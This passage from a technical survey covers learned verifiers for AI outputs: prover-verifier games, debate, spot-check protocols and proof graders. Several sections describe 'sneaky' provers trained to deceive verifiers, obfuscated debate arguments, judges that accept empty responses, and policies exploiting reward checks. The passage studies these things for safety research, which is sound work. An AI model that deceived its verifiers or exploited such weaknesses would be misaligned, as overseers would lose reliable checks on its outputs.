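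With both measured error rates fixed at 5%, the bound guarantees a precision of 90% when $\kappa/\alpha=1$ and about 61% when $\kappa/\alpha=10$. When $\kappa/\alpha$ is above roughly 16, the bound is no better than guessing. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa/\alpha$ is moderate, but they cannot confirm that $\kappa$ is small for a real dataset. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound always held, but it was far below the measured precision when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

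For small inputs, Morgana can try every possible message. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven features from a table with 14 columns. If no choice fools Arthur on an input, the set of false acceptances for that input is empty. The share of inputs on which some choice does fool Arthur is exactly the $\varepsilon$ of per-problem soundness, and ordinary sampling bounds apply to it. A tester can rarely measure per-problem soundness for a learned verifier, and can do so here only because there are few possible messages.

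*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) describes how regulators could require commercial classifiers to have high completeness and soundness, with an auditor trying to fool Arthur. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to accept only men and penalised Merlin for showing a person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin signalled sex by showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required at least 90% soundness, Merlin showed the person's sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, about chance level. An auditor whose Morgana was much weaker than the company's Merlin could still miss this kind of signalling.

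### Helpful and sneaky language models

Kirchner and colleagues were the first to play the game with large language models on a substantial task. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. One model acted as both provers, depending on its prompt. Each prover earned reward for convincing the verifier, the helpful one with correct solutions and the sneaky one with wrong solutions.

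In each round, a new verifier first learned to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using samples from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. A new prover then trained against that verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models started from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's training data carried over.

In the theorem, a solution that fits the prover's role always earns a higher reward than one that doesn't, however convincing the latter is. A reward close to this rule worked badly in practice, probably because the two provers drifted into different styles and the verifier could recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. The reward that worked best gave a flat penalty to any solution that the verifier scored below average, whether or not it fitted the role. A very small classifier could tell helpful from sneaky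 solutions almost perfectly in the first round, but did little better than chance by the last.

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. These provers needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained exploitable until the fifth round. Even smaller verifiers made training unstable, and verifiers as large as the prover didn't become more robust. This may be because a prover of similar size can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, though poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result.

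These tests support soundness only against provers that start from this model and train for at most 8,000 steps with one of three rewards. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks are far from complete.

They also asked whether solutions that a small model can check are easier for people to check. In the main study, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgements, with up to 45 seconds for each solution. When the prover trained only to get the right answer, people became slower and less accurate as training went on, and the late solutions were largely unintelligible. When it trained against the verifier, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds. They judged its final solutions about as well as those of the initial model, which solved fewer problems.

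About half of the solutions in that study were wrong, but none came from the sneaky prover. The study therefore shows that people can spot honest mistakes, but it doesn't test whether they can spot deliberately deceptive ones. The evidence about sneaky solutions comes from a pilot with ten people, whose accuracy fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

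Making solutions checkable lowered the prover's accuracy. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap the legibility tax. They suggest it may be avoidable, because the model had to use the same text both to work out its answer and to prove it.

### A separate translator

Kim and Lee use separate models to solve a problem and to make the solution checkable. They first train a solver only to get the right answer, then freeze its weights. A translator rewrites each solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator receives the true answer and writes a convincing argument for a different one. At a verifier-first equilibrium, the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier is complete and sound.

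They tested this with Llama-2-7B as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier.

| Model | Accuracy on school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as in Kirchner and colleagues' game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. The comparison with the single prover is less clear because, as Kim and Lee point out, that prover had no separate space to reason before writing its proof. This may explain much of its poor result.

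The solver is still wrong 43% of the time, and a faithful translator has to write up those answers too. The arrangement is useful only if the verifier rejects them, and the accuracy figures don't show how often it does. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had improved. Kim and Lee judged the sample translations shorter and better structured, but they did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

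### Verifiers that ask questions

In all of these games, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this one-message format limits what the equilibrium guarantees. Anil and colleagues' result requires a protocol with no soundness error, and such a protocol with only one message can handle only problems with short static proofs. Interactive proofs get most of their power from allowing a small error, which repetition reduces.

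Once the verifier can err, equilibria no longer match valid protocols. A valid protocol may not be an equilibrium, since a prover can gain by switching from an honest message to one that passes more often. There may also be equilibria that are not valid protocols, because the players' losses are averages. Suppose a verifier can use one of two rules. The first is always right on common questions but wrong 99% of the time on the 1% that are rare, while the second is wrong 40% of the time on every question. Their average losses are about 0.05 and 0.51, so minimizing average loss selects the first rule. But only the second gives a valid proof system, because its error rate is below one half on every question and a majority vote over independent runs can make it as small as desired.

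Hammond and Adam-Day therefore replace the averages with worst cases. Let $W_1$ be the verifier's highest error probability on any true claim and $W_0$ its highest on any false one. Their game, which they call nip (for neural interactive proof), has the losses

$$\mathcal{L}_V=W_1+W_0,\qquad \mathcal{L}_P=W_1-W_0,$$

and the verifier may ask the prover questions over several rounds. They prove that the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proof systems, provided that one exists. A version with two provers who can't communicate during questioning is more powerful still, because the verifier can compare their answers.

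The worst case over all inputs is hard to compute. One solution is to add an adversary that selects the hardest true claim and the hardest false one. Adding it does not change the equilibria. But the experiments used simpler training methods, so they test the communication protocols more than the theorem.

In the first experiment, small networks decided whether two graphs were relabelled copies of each other. Only the nip verifier learned to use its prover well, and it became almost perfect. A verifier that can ask questions has the easy strategy of picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other. This strategy isn't available when the prover sends only a single message.

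The second experiment tested checking Python programs, with GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Over eight rounds, both models trained on conversations that had ended in a correct verdict. The two versions of nip improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, more than the other protocols did. Most protocols also reduced the share of programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts.

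Part of the protocols' advantage over the lone verifier came from the training method. Keeping only correct verdicts in the training data had made the lone verifier reject too often. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verdicts with the true label, the lone verifier's average accuracy rose sharply, while the protocols' averages rose or fell only slightly. The share of persistent errors fell for every protocol, and debate between two provers then did particularly well.

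### Adversarially trained process reward models

The same idea can supply training data for process reward models (PRMs), which otherwise need expensive step labels. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a generator to corrupt single steps of correct solutions. The generator's reward is 1 if the altered step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if it is wrong and the PRM rejects it, and −1 if it is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. Half of the solution steps it trains on are correct originals, and the rest come from current and past generators, so that it still catches the kinds of errors earlier generators produced.

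They used the PRM to guide four solvers through mathematics problems and reported an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest PRM trained in another way. A simple average over their five main benchmarks gives a smaller gain, 1.8 to 2.9 points depending on the solver. All the improvement came from problems unlike the training data. On MATH-500, which comes from the same dataset as the training problems, the other PRM did equally well or slightly better. This fits the purpose of the method, since a generator that keeps changing its errors should help most with unfamiliar errors.

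Solver accuracy is only indirect evidence of soundness. A PRM can guide an ordinary solver well and still have errors that a prover trained against it would find. The PRM can also learn errors from its labels. A program decides whether a corrupted step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and operations with a reference solution, so it can mistake a valid alternative for an error or miss a real error.

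Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has a Nash equilibrium, but such an equilibrium isn't necessarily sound. To stabilise training, they reward both players for keeping some randomness in their choices. At equilibrium, the PRM therefore has a nonzero probability of accepting any given wrong step.

### From equilibrium to guarantee

The theorems describe a verifier at equilibrium. To apply them to a trained verifier, a developer must also assume that training reached the equilibrium, that the training prover found the best available attack, and that later provers will be no stronger.

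No theorem shows that training large networks reaches the equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges to a good protocol, but only in a toy game where the prover sends one of a few symbols. Juneja and colleagues proved fast convergence for an idealised version of their game, in which the players adjust probabilities directly, but they explicitly do not claim that their networks reach the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues aim only for an approximate local equilibrium.

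An experiment presented at a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) shows how training can fail. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. It addresses a weakness of earlier debate protocols, in which a dishonest debater could split a false claim into many parts so that nobody could feasibly find the false one. The new protocol works as follows:

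1. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim on which the estimator seems most mistaken, and the process repeats with that subclaim.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted judge decides whether it is true.

The estimator doesn't have to locate the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and it can't tell which, it can give each a probability of 0.9 and be right on average. The expected reward is then positive for an honest prover and negative for a dishonest one. This holds only if the judge is right, the estimator responds optimally, and small errors in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the verdict on the main claim much.

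Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, with larger language models as the judge. In their measurements, the prover hardly moved from its initial policy, and its average reward stayed negative or near zero. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear trend. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The abstract describes a more dramatic result, in which the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

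They attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. But the limitations they list give good reasons to doubt this. The models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's verdicts were noisy. The main runs lasted at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, at most 20 times in total. They also didn't test deliberately obscured arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against prover-estimator debate at larger scale.

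Judging a verifier by the prover's results can be misleading, because a prover that never wins looks much the same whether the verifier is sound or the prover has failed to learn. A developer could distinguish the two cases by training the same prover against a verifier with a known flaw and checking whether the prover finds it.

**The training prover is a best response.** At a true equilibrium, the prover finds a false acceptance whenever one exists. A real prover finds only some of them. Suppose that on any problem where the set $F_x$ of false acceptances isn't empty, the prover finds a member of it with probability at least $h$. If it fools the verifier on a share $s$ of all problems, then

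$$\Pr[F_x\neq\emptyset]\;\le\;\frac{s}{h}.$$

With $s=0.1\%$ and $h=0.5$, the verifier is unsound on at most 0.2% of problems. With $h=0.001$, the bound is 100%, which is useless. The developer can measure $s$ but not $h$, because measuring $h$ would require knowing about the false acceptances that the prover missed. For a verifier that accepts any answer followed by a secret 128-bit string, $h$ is practically zero. The prover would never find the string, so the verifier would never receive a training example that could remove the flaw.

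Wäldchen and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a weaker requirement. Their bound concerns only the features Merlin uses, so Morgana only has to match Merlin, and a developer can give both the same architecture and training. A verifier of written proofs has no similar shortcut, because a deceptive argument need not resemble anything the honest prover writes.

Kirchner and colleagues' restriction to provers from one model family assumes that later provers are no stronger. The restriction is reasonable when a developer controls which model submits answers, but it doesn't cover the next model. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger provers make errors that are harder to catch, even when the provers aren't trying to deceive.

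A prover can also gain an advantage without being larger, by training against the released verifier for longer than any attacker did in testing. Anil and colleagues' stress test imitates this by freezing the verifier and giving the prover far more resources. A developer can run that test with well more resources than users are likely to use, and can limit how many verdicts each user receives. If the weights leak, or a new model needs fewer attempts to find an exploit, the developer has to repeat the test and probably retrain the verifier.

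## Protocols that tolerate mistakes by the verifier

Adversarial training is meant to make a learned verifier sound. The alternative is to keep an exact protocol with a soundness proof, and to use fallible judgement only for small steps that have a limited effect on the verdict. How much of the soundness guarantee still holds depends on whether the mistakes come from the prover, the judge that the protocol consults, or the verifier as it carries out its checks.

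### Self-proving models

The soundness guarantee holds best when only the prover is learned. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) study models that give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier, an ordinary algorithm with proven completeness and soundness. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result.

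Such a proof can be very short. To show that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, a prover can supply the integers $u=1$ and $v=-1$. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that $212u+159v=53$. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 divides the left-hand side, so it also divides 53 and can't be larger, which means no prover can pass both checks with a wrong answer.

A model is $\beta$-self-proving if, on problems drawn from a distribution $D$, it convinces the verifier of its answer with probability at least $\beta$. If the verifier's soundness error is $\delta_s$, then

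$$\beta\;\le\;\Pr[\text{accepted}]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{right}]+\Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}]\;\le\;\Pr[\text{right}]+\delta_s ,$$

so the model is right with probability at least $\beta-\delta_s$. The soundness bound also covers each individual answer, which an accuracy score does not. With $\delta_s=2^{-20}$, a user who rejects failed answers and asks again up to 1,000 times has less than a 0.1% chance of ever accepting a wrong one.

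Completeness is the only guarantee that becomes an average over problems. In a classical proof system, some honest prover can convince the verifier on every problem, but a learned prover may fail on unusual ones. It may also give the right answer and then fail to prove it, because completeness doesn't cover a prover that only approximately follows the honest strategy. In either case the user gets no answer, which is usually less harmful than a wrong one.

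Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In transcript learning, the model imitates records of an honest prover's successful conversations with the verifier. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own conversations and learns from those the verifier accepts. Their convergence theorem covers only transcript learning and assumes a concave training objective, which neural networks generally don't have. But the verifier's soundness doesn't depend on how well training works.

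They regard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train reasoning models, as an implementation of the second method. The soundness guarantee carries over only if the verifier has been proven sound. Developers often use unit tests and answer-matching programs that haven't been, and policies have learned to exploit some of them.

### Debate over a computation that consults a judge

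A self-proving model needs an exact definition of a right answer. When correctness depends on judgement, a designer can still write an exact program for everything else and have it send each question of judgement to an oracle $O$, a black box that answers yes or no. The oracle could be a human expert, a database or a learned judge. For example, a program $C$ might divide a long document into 10,000 passages, ask the oracle whether each is acceptable, and approve the document if the oracle answers yes for at least 9,000. $C^O(x)$ denotes the program's output on document $x$.

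The prover claims that $C^O(x)=1$, and the verifier must check this with far fewer than 10,000 questions. The classical interactive proofs for PSPACE don't help, because they require a mathematical description of the whole computation, and there is no such description of the oracle.

Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover that argues the opposite side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, assuming provers with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues recount that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) then developed doubly-efficient debate, in which the provers run in polynomial time. In Paradise's outline, the verifier runs in sublinear time, so it could not carry out the computation itself.

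A simple protocol shows why a second prover is useful. Suppose two provers have run the same million-step program and disagree about its output. The verifier asks both what was in the program's memory halfway through. If they agree, the dispute concerns the second half, and if they disagree, it concerns the first. After about 20 such questions, the verifier has found a single step where the provers agree about the memory before it but not after it. The verifier carries out that step itself, with at most one call to the oracle, and sees which prover is wrong. It therefore rejects a false claim as long as one prover is honest.

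In this simple version, the oracle must always give the same answer to the same question, or an honest prover could lose because the answer changed. The protocol also has no way to challenge the oracle's answers. Zhang and colleagues note that the formal work on debate defines correctness by human judgements.

Chen and colleagues are more concerned about the provers. Debate requires two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth, and proper incentives for both. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. A dishonest debater may be able to hide a flaw where its opponent can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses this problem.

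### One prover and random spot checks

Chen and colleagues therefore look for protocols with a single prover. They cite a result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no such protocol can work efficiently for every computation with an oracle. The obstacle is a computation whose output depends on every answer being right.

Suppose a program asks an oracle 10,000 yes-or-no questions and outputs 1 if the number of yes answers is odd. The oracle's answers are random, and the number of yes answers happens to be even. A dishonest prover reverses one randomly chosen answer in its records, then behaves exactly as an honest prover would if those records were true. The verifier can detect the lie only by asking the oracle that question. If it asks 300 of the questions, it misses the lie with probability 97%. It then has to accept, because completeness requires it to accept an honest prover that sends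 the same messages.

To avoid this problem, a protocol needs a further assumption about the computation or the oracle. Chen and colleagues' main assumption is that the computation is **$\varepsilon$-robust**, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the oracle's answers change. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the later questions are recalculated after each change. The document program is 1%-robust when the number of acceptable passages is well away from 9,000. With 8,800 acceptable passages, for example, changing 100 answers could not get the document approved.

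Their simplest protocol for robust computations works as follows:

1. The prover runs the whole program, records every question and answer, and commits to the list by sending the verifier a short hash of it.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this hash, and that the program asks exactly these questions and outputs 1 if it receives these answers. This step requires no calls to the oracle.
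3. The verifier picks $q$ entries at random. The prover reveals them, with proof that they match the hash, and the verifier puts each question to the oracle.
4. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and all $q$ answers match.

If more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the listed answers are false, all $q$ checks miss them with probability at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^q\;\le\;e^{-\varepsilon q}.$$

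If a smaller share are false, the verifier may well miss them, but they do no harm. The proof in step 2 shows that the program outputs 1 with the listed answers, and robustness means it would also output 1 with the true ones.

For $\varepsilon=1\%$, the paper's choice of $q=2/\varepsilon$ gives 200 checks, which miss every false answer with probability at most 13.4%. With 300 checks, this falls to about 5%. The table shows how this probability depends on the number of false answers.

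| False answers among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.00002% |

The number of checks depends on $\varepsilon$, not on the length of the list, so 300 checks would work equally well for ten million judgements. As in Freivalds' check, the prover must commit before the verifier makes its random choice.

The hash makes this protocol only computationally sound. Chen and colleagues also construct statistically sound protocols, which don't use a hash. If no question depends on earlier answers, the prover instead proves that the questions it reveals are the ones the program asks. If some do, it also sends checksums of its list at the start. Many lists share a checksum, but at most one of them is close to the true list, which stops the prover from changing its answers later. The table compares the number of oracle calls,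 ignoring logarithmic factors, where $2^{-\sigma}$ is the soundness error of the statistically sound protocols.

| Assumption | Soundness | Oracle calls by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-robust, no question depends on earlier answers | Statistical | about $\sigma/\varepsilon$ |
| $\varepsilon$-robust, questions in $d$ successive levels | Statistical | about $\sigma d/\varepsilon$ |
| $\varepsilon$-robust, questions in any order | Computational | about $1/\varepsilon$ |
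| The oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Computational | 1 |

The protocol in the last row doesn't need robustness. The prover commits to two polynomials, $G$ for the questions and $F$ for the answers. $F(i)$ should be the oracle's answer to question $G(i)$. The verifier picks a random point $u$ from a huge finite field and checks that $F(u)=O(G(u))$. If any recorded answer is false, $F$ and $O(G)$ are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree at most $k$ agree on at most $k$ points. If $k$ is a million and the field has $2^{128}$ elements, a single check misses the error with probability about $3\times10^{-33}$.

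But the random point $u$ almost never corresponds to a real question, so the verifier must query the oracle at points with no ordinary meaning. This is possible if the oracle is a database, which can be extended mathematically to provide these values, but not if it is a human expert.

Robustness is also a strong assumption for many tasks. Chen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract that is acceptable only if every passage is acceptable. When every passage is, changing the answer about one of them changes the outcome. They suggest using redundancy to make such tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

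Redundancy protects against random mistakes. If each person errs independently 10% of the time, a majority of five errs only 0.9% of the time. But the protocol needs robustness that holds whichever answers change, since a dishonest prover can choose which ones to falsify. For a contract with 100 passages and five opinions on each, reversing three of the 500 answers is enough to change the outcome. This is 0.6% of the answers, compared with 1% when there is one opinion per passage, so simple repetition makes the computation slightly less robust in this sense. Chen and colleagues leave it to future work to determine which tasks redundancy can make robust.

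### Mistakes by the oracle

Spot checks catch a prover that misreports the oracle's answers, but not errors in those answers. The guarantee concerns $C^O(x)$, the output computed from the oracle's actual answers, so the protocol treats the oracle's mistakes as correct.

A robust document program can tolerate some of these mistakes. Suppose its output would stay the same if up to 2% of an ideal judge's answers changed. If the prover's list differs from the oracle's answers on at most 1% of the questions, and the oracle differs from the ideal judge on at most another 1%, the output is still correct. To rely on this, the developer would have to know that the oracle errs on at most 1% of the questions that arise in this computation, and the prover can influence those questions by choosing what to write.

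This is a serious weakness when the oracle is a learned judge. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted about two thirds of responses that had no content. A prover could fill a document with passages that exploit such an error and truthfully report that the judge approved each one. Every spot check would pass, because the verifier would ask the same judge the same questions.

The protocol makes it practical to use a better judge. If an expert needs ten minutes per passage, judging 10,000 passages takes about 1,700 hours, but judging 300 takes only 50. The developer could therefore use experts, or several experts per passage, instead of a cheap learned judge.

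However, the honest prover then has to know what the experts would say. In Chen and colleagues' model, the prover can consult the oracle as often as it needs to. If it instead has to predict the experts' answers and is right 99.5% of the time, there is only a 22% chance that all 300 spot checks match. A verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would need more checks to distinguish an honest prover with a 0.5% error rate from a dishonest one with slightly more than 1%. Chen and colleagues report no experiments, and their verifier must already have a full description of the program. Their open problems include tasks that nobody knows how to specify.

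### Accumulating evidence from fallible checks

Even with a reliable oracle, a verifier may make mistakes when carrying out the protocol. This is likely if the verifier is a person who compares records or does arithmetic by hand. Zhang and colleagues study a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and checks the details the model supplies.

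Suppose that a correctly executed check passes a false claim with probability at most $q$, and that the person executes it correctly with probability at least $c$. Even if every botched check passes, a false claim still fails with probability at least $c(1-q)$. So the check as actually carried out passes it with probability at most

$$\bar q\;=\;1-c(1-q).$$

For Freivalds' check, $q=1/2$. If the person executes it correctly at least 90% of the time, $\bar q=0.55$.

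The person tracks the evidence with a running value $M$, which starts at 1. Each passed check divides $M$ by that check's $\bar q$. A failed check sets $M$ to 0 and ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim once $M$ reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest tolerable chance of accepting a false claim. If the allotted number of rounds runs out first, they reject the claim.

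The proof that this works uses the expected value of $M$. If the claim is false, then after any history of questions and answers,

$$\mathbb{E}[M_m\mid\text{history}]\;=\;\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{history}]\cdot\frac{M_{m-1}}{\bar q}\;\le\;M_{m-1}.$$

The process is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value, so its expected value at the end of the review is at most its starting value of 1. The value is at least $1/\delta$ whenever the person accepts. If the person accepted a false claim with probability greater than $\delta$, the expected value at the end would be greater than $\delta\times 1/\delta=1$, a contradiction.

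Suppose $\bar q=0.6$ for every check and the target is $\delta=1\%$, so $M$ must reach 100. After nine passed checks, $M=1/0.6^9\approx 99.2$, so the person needs a tenth, which raises $M$ to about 165. A true claim must also pass all ten checks, and it can fail one if the language model answers inadequately or the person makes a mistake. If it passes each check with probability 0.98, regardless of earlier results, the person accepts it with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. A target of 0.1% would require 14 checks and lower this probability to about 75%.

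Unlike repetition with independent coins, this method allows different checks with different error bounds, and the person can choose each check after seeing the earlier answers. But each bound has to hold after every possible history and for every prover strategy. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow a model to serve as the checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has such a bound, so an average error rate isn't enough. If a developer ran a deterministic judge ten times and used its average false acceptance rate of 60% as the bound for each run, the developer would calculate a combined rate of at most 0.6%, but the actual rate would still be 60%.

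A developer who was more cautious about a learned judge might set the bound at 0.99. Reaching $M=100$ would then take 459 passed checks, and a true claim that passes each check with probability 0.98 would almost never pass them all. No known method establishes even this bound for a language-model judge against every prover.

The structure of a task can provide a bound on the chance of catching an error, but sometimes only a weak one. If a schedule must meet 100 requirements and violates one, a randomly chosen check catches the violation 1% of the time, or 0.9% if the person does 90% of checks correctly. Reducing the chance that the schedule passes every check to 5% then takes 332 checks. If the person spends four fifths of the rounds on follow-up questions suggested by the conversation, which have no guaranteed chance of exposing a conflict, it takes 1,663 rounds. Checking all 100 requirements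 once would be quicker. Freivalds' check needs far fewer repetitions because a single wrong entry in the matrix affects the result for half of the random vectors.

When a good local check exists, it can be better than an exact check of the whole claim. In an example with 20-row matrices, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person multiplies the matrices directly without error 93.8% of the time. This gives a false acceptance bound of 6.2%, which misses their 5% target. Five rounds of Freivalds' check take the same total effort, lower the bound to 3.3%, and accept a true claim at least 91% of the time. The human reliability figures are assumptions, and direct multiplication would also meet the target if it were half as demanding. Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably enough.

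### Experiments with language models as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also report experiments in which a language model replaces the person. The experiments draw mostly on the deliberation method in *Trust but Verify*. A prover model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five specific claims. A verifier model can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The main result is how often the verifier accepts an answer that the prover never changed.

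The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures for GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the two sets of expert-level questions.

| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right first answers accepted | Wrong first answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
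| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 (57%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| HLE | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA, the first two verifiers accepted right answers far more often than wrong ones. On HLE, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, and only 15% of the answers it accepted were right. These verifiers had no prescribed checks and kept no running value $M$, so the experiments don't test the theorem. They show what can happen when a model chooses what to challenge and when to stop.

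In two further tests, Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to every GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences when Sonnet argued for a plausible wrong option. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, but this difference could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes. One likely reason is that honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, where Haiku is also weaker, while the deceptive tests included all the easy ones. However, only 47 first answers were honestly wrong, so this difference could also be due to chance. Sonnet was not trained against Haiku, and a prover that was might succeed much more often.

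*Trust but Verify* compares deliberation with self-consistency, which samples eight answers and trusts the result only if all eight agree. With Sonnet on GPQA, self-consistency trusted 72% of the answers, and 91.5% of those were right. Deliberation with Haiku trusted 77%, and 84.2% of those were right, with less than half as many model calls. Zhang and colleagues' counts for the same two models imply 55% and 93.5%, and the papers do not explain the difference. Requiring Haiku to make at least one challenge raised the accuracy of trusted answers to 89.9% but lowered the share of answers trusted to 65%. The two methods made partly different mistakes, and 96.3% of the answers that both trusted were right.

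The choice of verifier also mattered. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover and Flash-Lite as the verifier, challenges lasted 1.9 rounds on average, and the answers the verifier accepted were 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the rest. With GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier and up to six attempts per question, the average rose to 14.3 rounds and the gap to 17.3 points. The answers GPT-5.5-pro accepted were 97.3% accurate, no better than those Flash-Lite accepted, but it accepted more answers.

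The paper describes the disappearance of this gap on HLE as a warning, available without ground truth, that the verifier can't judge the questions reliably. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right. A developer would therefore need a labelled sample of similar questions to find out whether a verifier's acceptance is evidence that an answer is right.

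## Checking mathematical proofs: learned graders and proof assistants

In mathematics, a learned verifier can be compared with an exact one. A language model can grade a proof written in ordinary English, though it may grade it wrongly. A proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, doesn't make such errors, but someone first has to translate the question into that language, and the translation may be wrong. Researchers now use both on open problems.

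### A grader for written proofs

A reward for right final answers does not teach a model to write valid proofs, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a grader that reads the proof itself, without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a language model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The scores were 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The grader lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score $s'$. Its reward in training is $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematician's score.

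This reward does not depend on the list of faults, so the grader could miss the real fault in a bad proof, invent another and still earn full reward. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. On held-out proofs, the average mark rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grader's scores stayed the same. Those marks came from the meta-verifier used in training, so part of the rise may only show that the grader had learned to write reports that this model marks highly.

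### What the second model adds to soundness

The meta-verifier examines only the faults that the grader reports. Under its instructions, a report of no faults counts as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. It can therefore remove false alarms but cannot catch missed faults, so its direct benefit is to completeness. It can also harm soundness by dismissing a real fault.

The meta-verifier's indirect effect on soundness may be more useful. With fewer false alarms, a developer can run the grader many times and reject a proof for a single confirmed fault. Suppose each report on a correct proof has an independent 10% chance of containing a false alarm. The chance that 64 reports contain none is only 0.1%. If the meta-verifier removes 95% of the false alarms, this rises to 73%, which makes the strict rule practical. If a real fault shows up in only one report in 20, there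 is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 reports will identify it, and the proof will be rejected provided that the meta-verifier confirms the fault. More reports do not help if the grader never detects the fault.

Shao and colleagues used a similar rule to label new training proofs automatically. The grader writes several reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier votes on every report that alleges a fault. If the meta-verifier upholds enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it upholds no alleged fault, the proof gets a 1. Other proofs go to a human or are discarded. This procedure replaced human labels entirely in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no error rate. When every report misses a fault, the proof is labelled correct and the next grader learns from that label, which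 turns a verification error into a specification error for the next round.

### Training the generator

The generator, which writes the proofs, also assesses its own work. Let $s$ now be the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ the generator's score for itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's mark for the self-assessment. For a correctly formatted output, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m .$$

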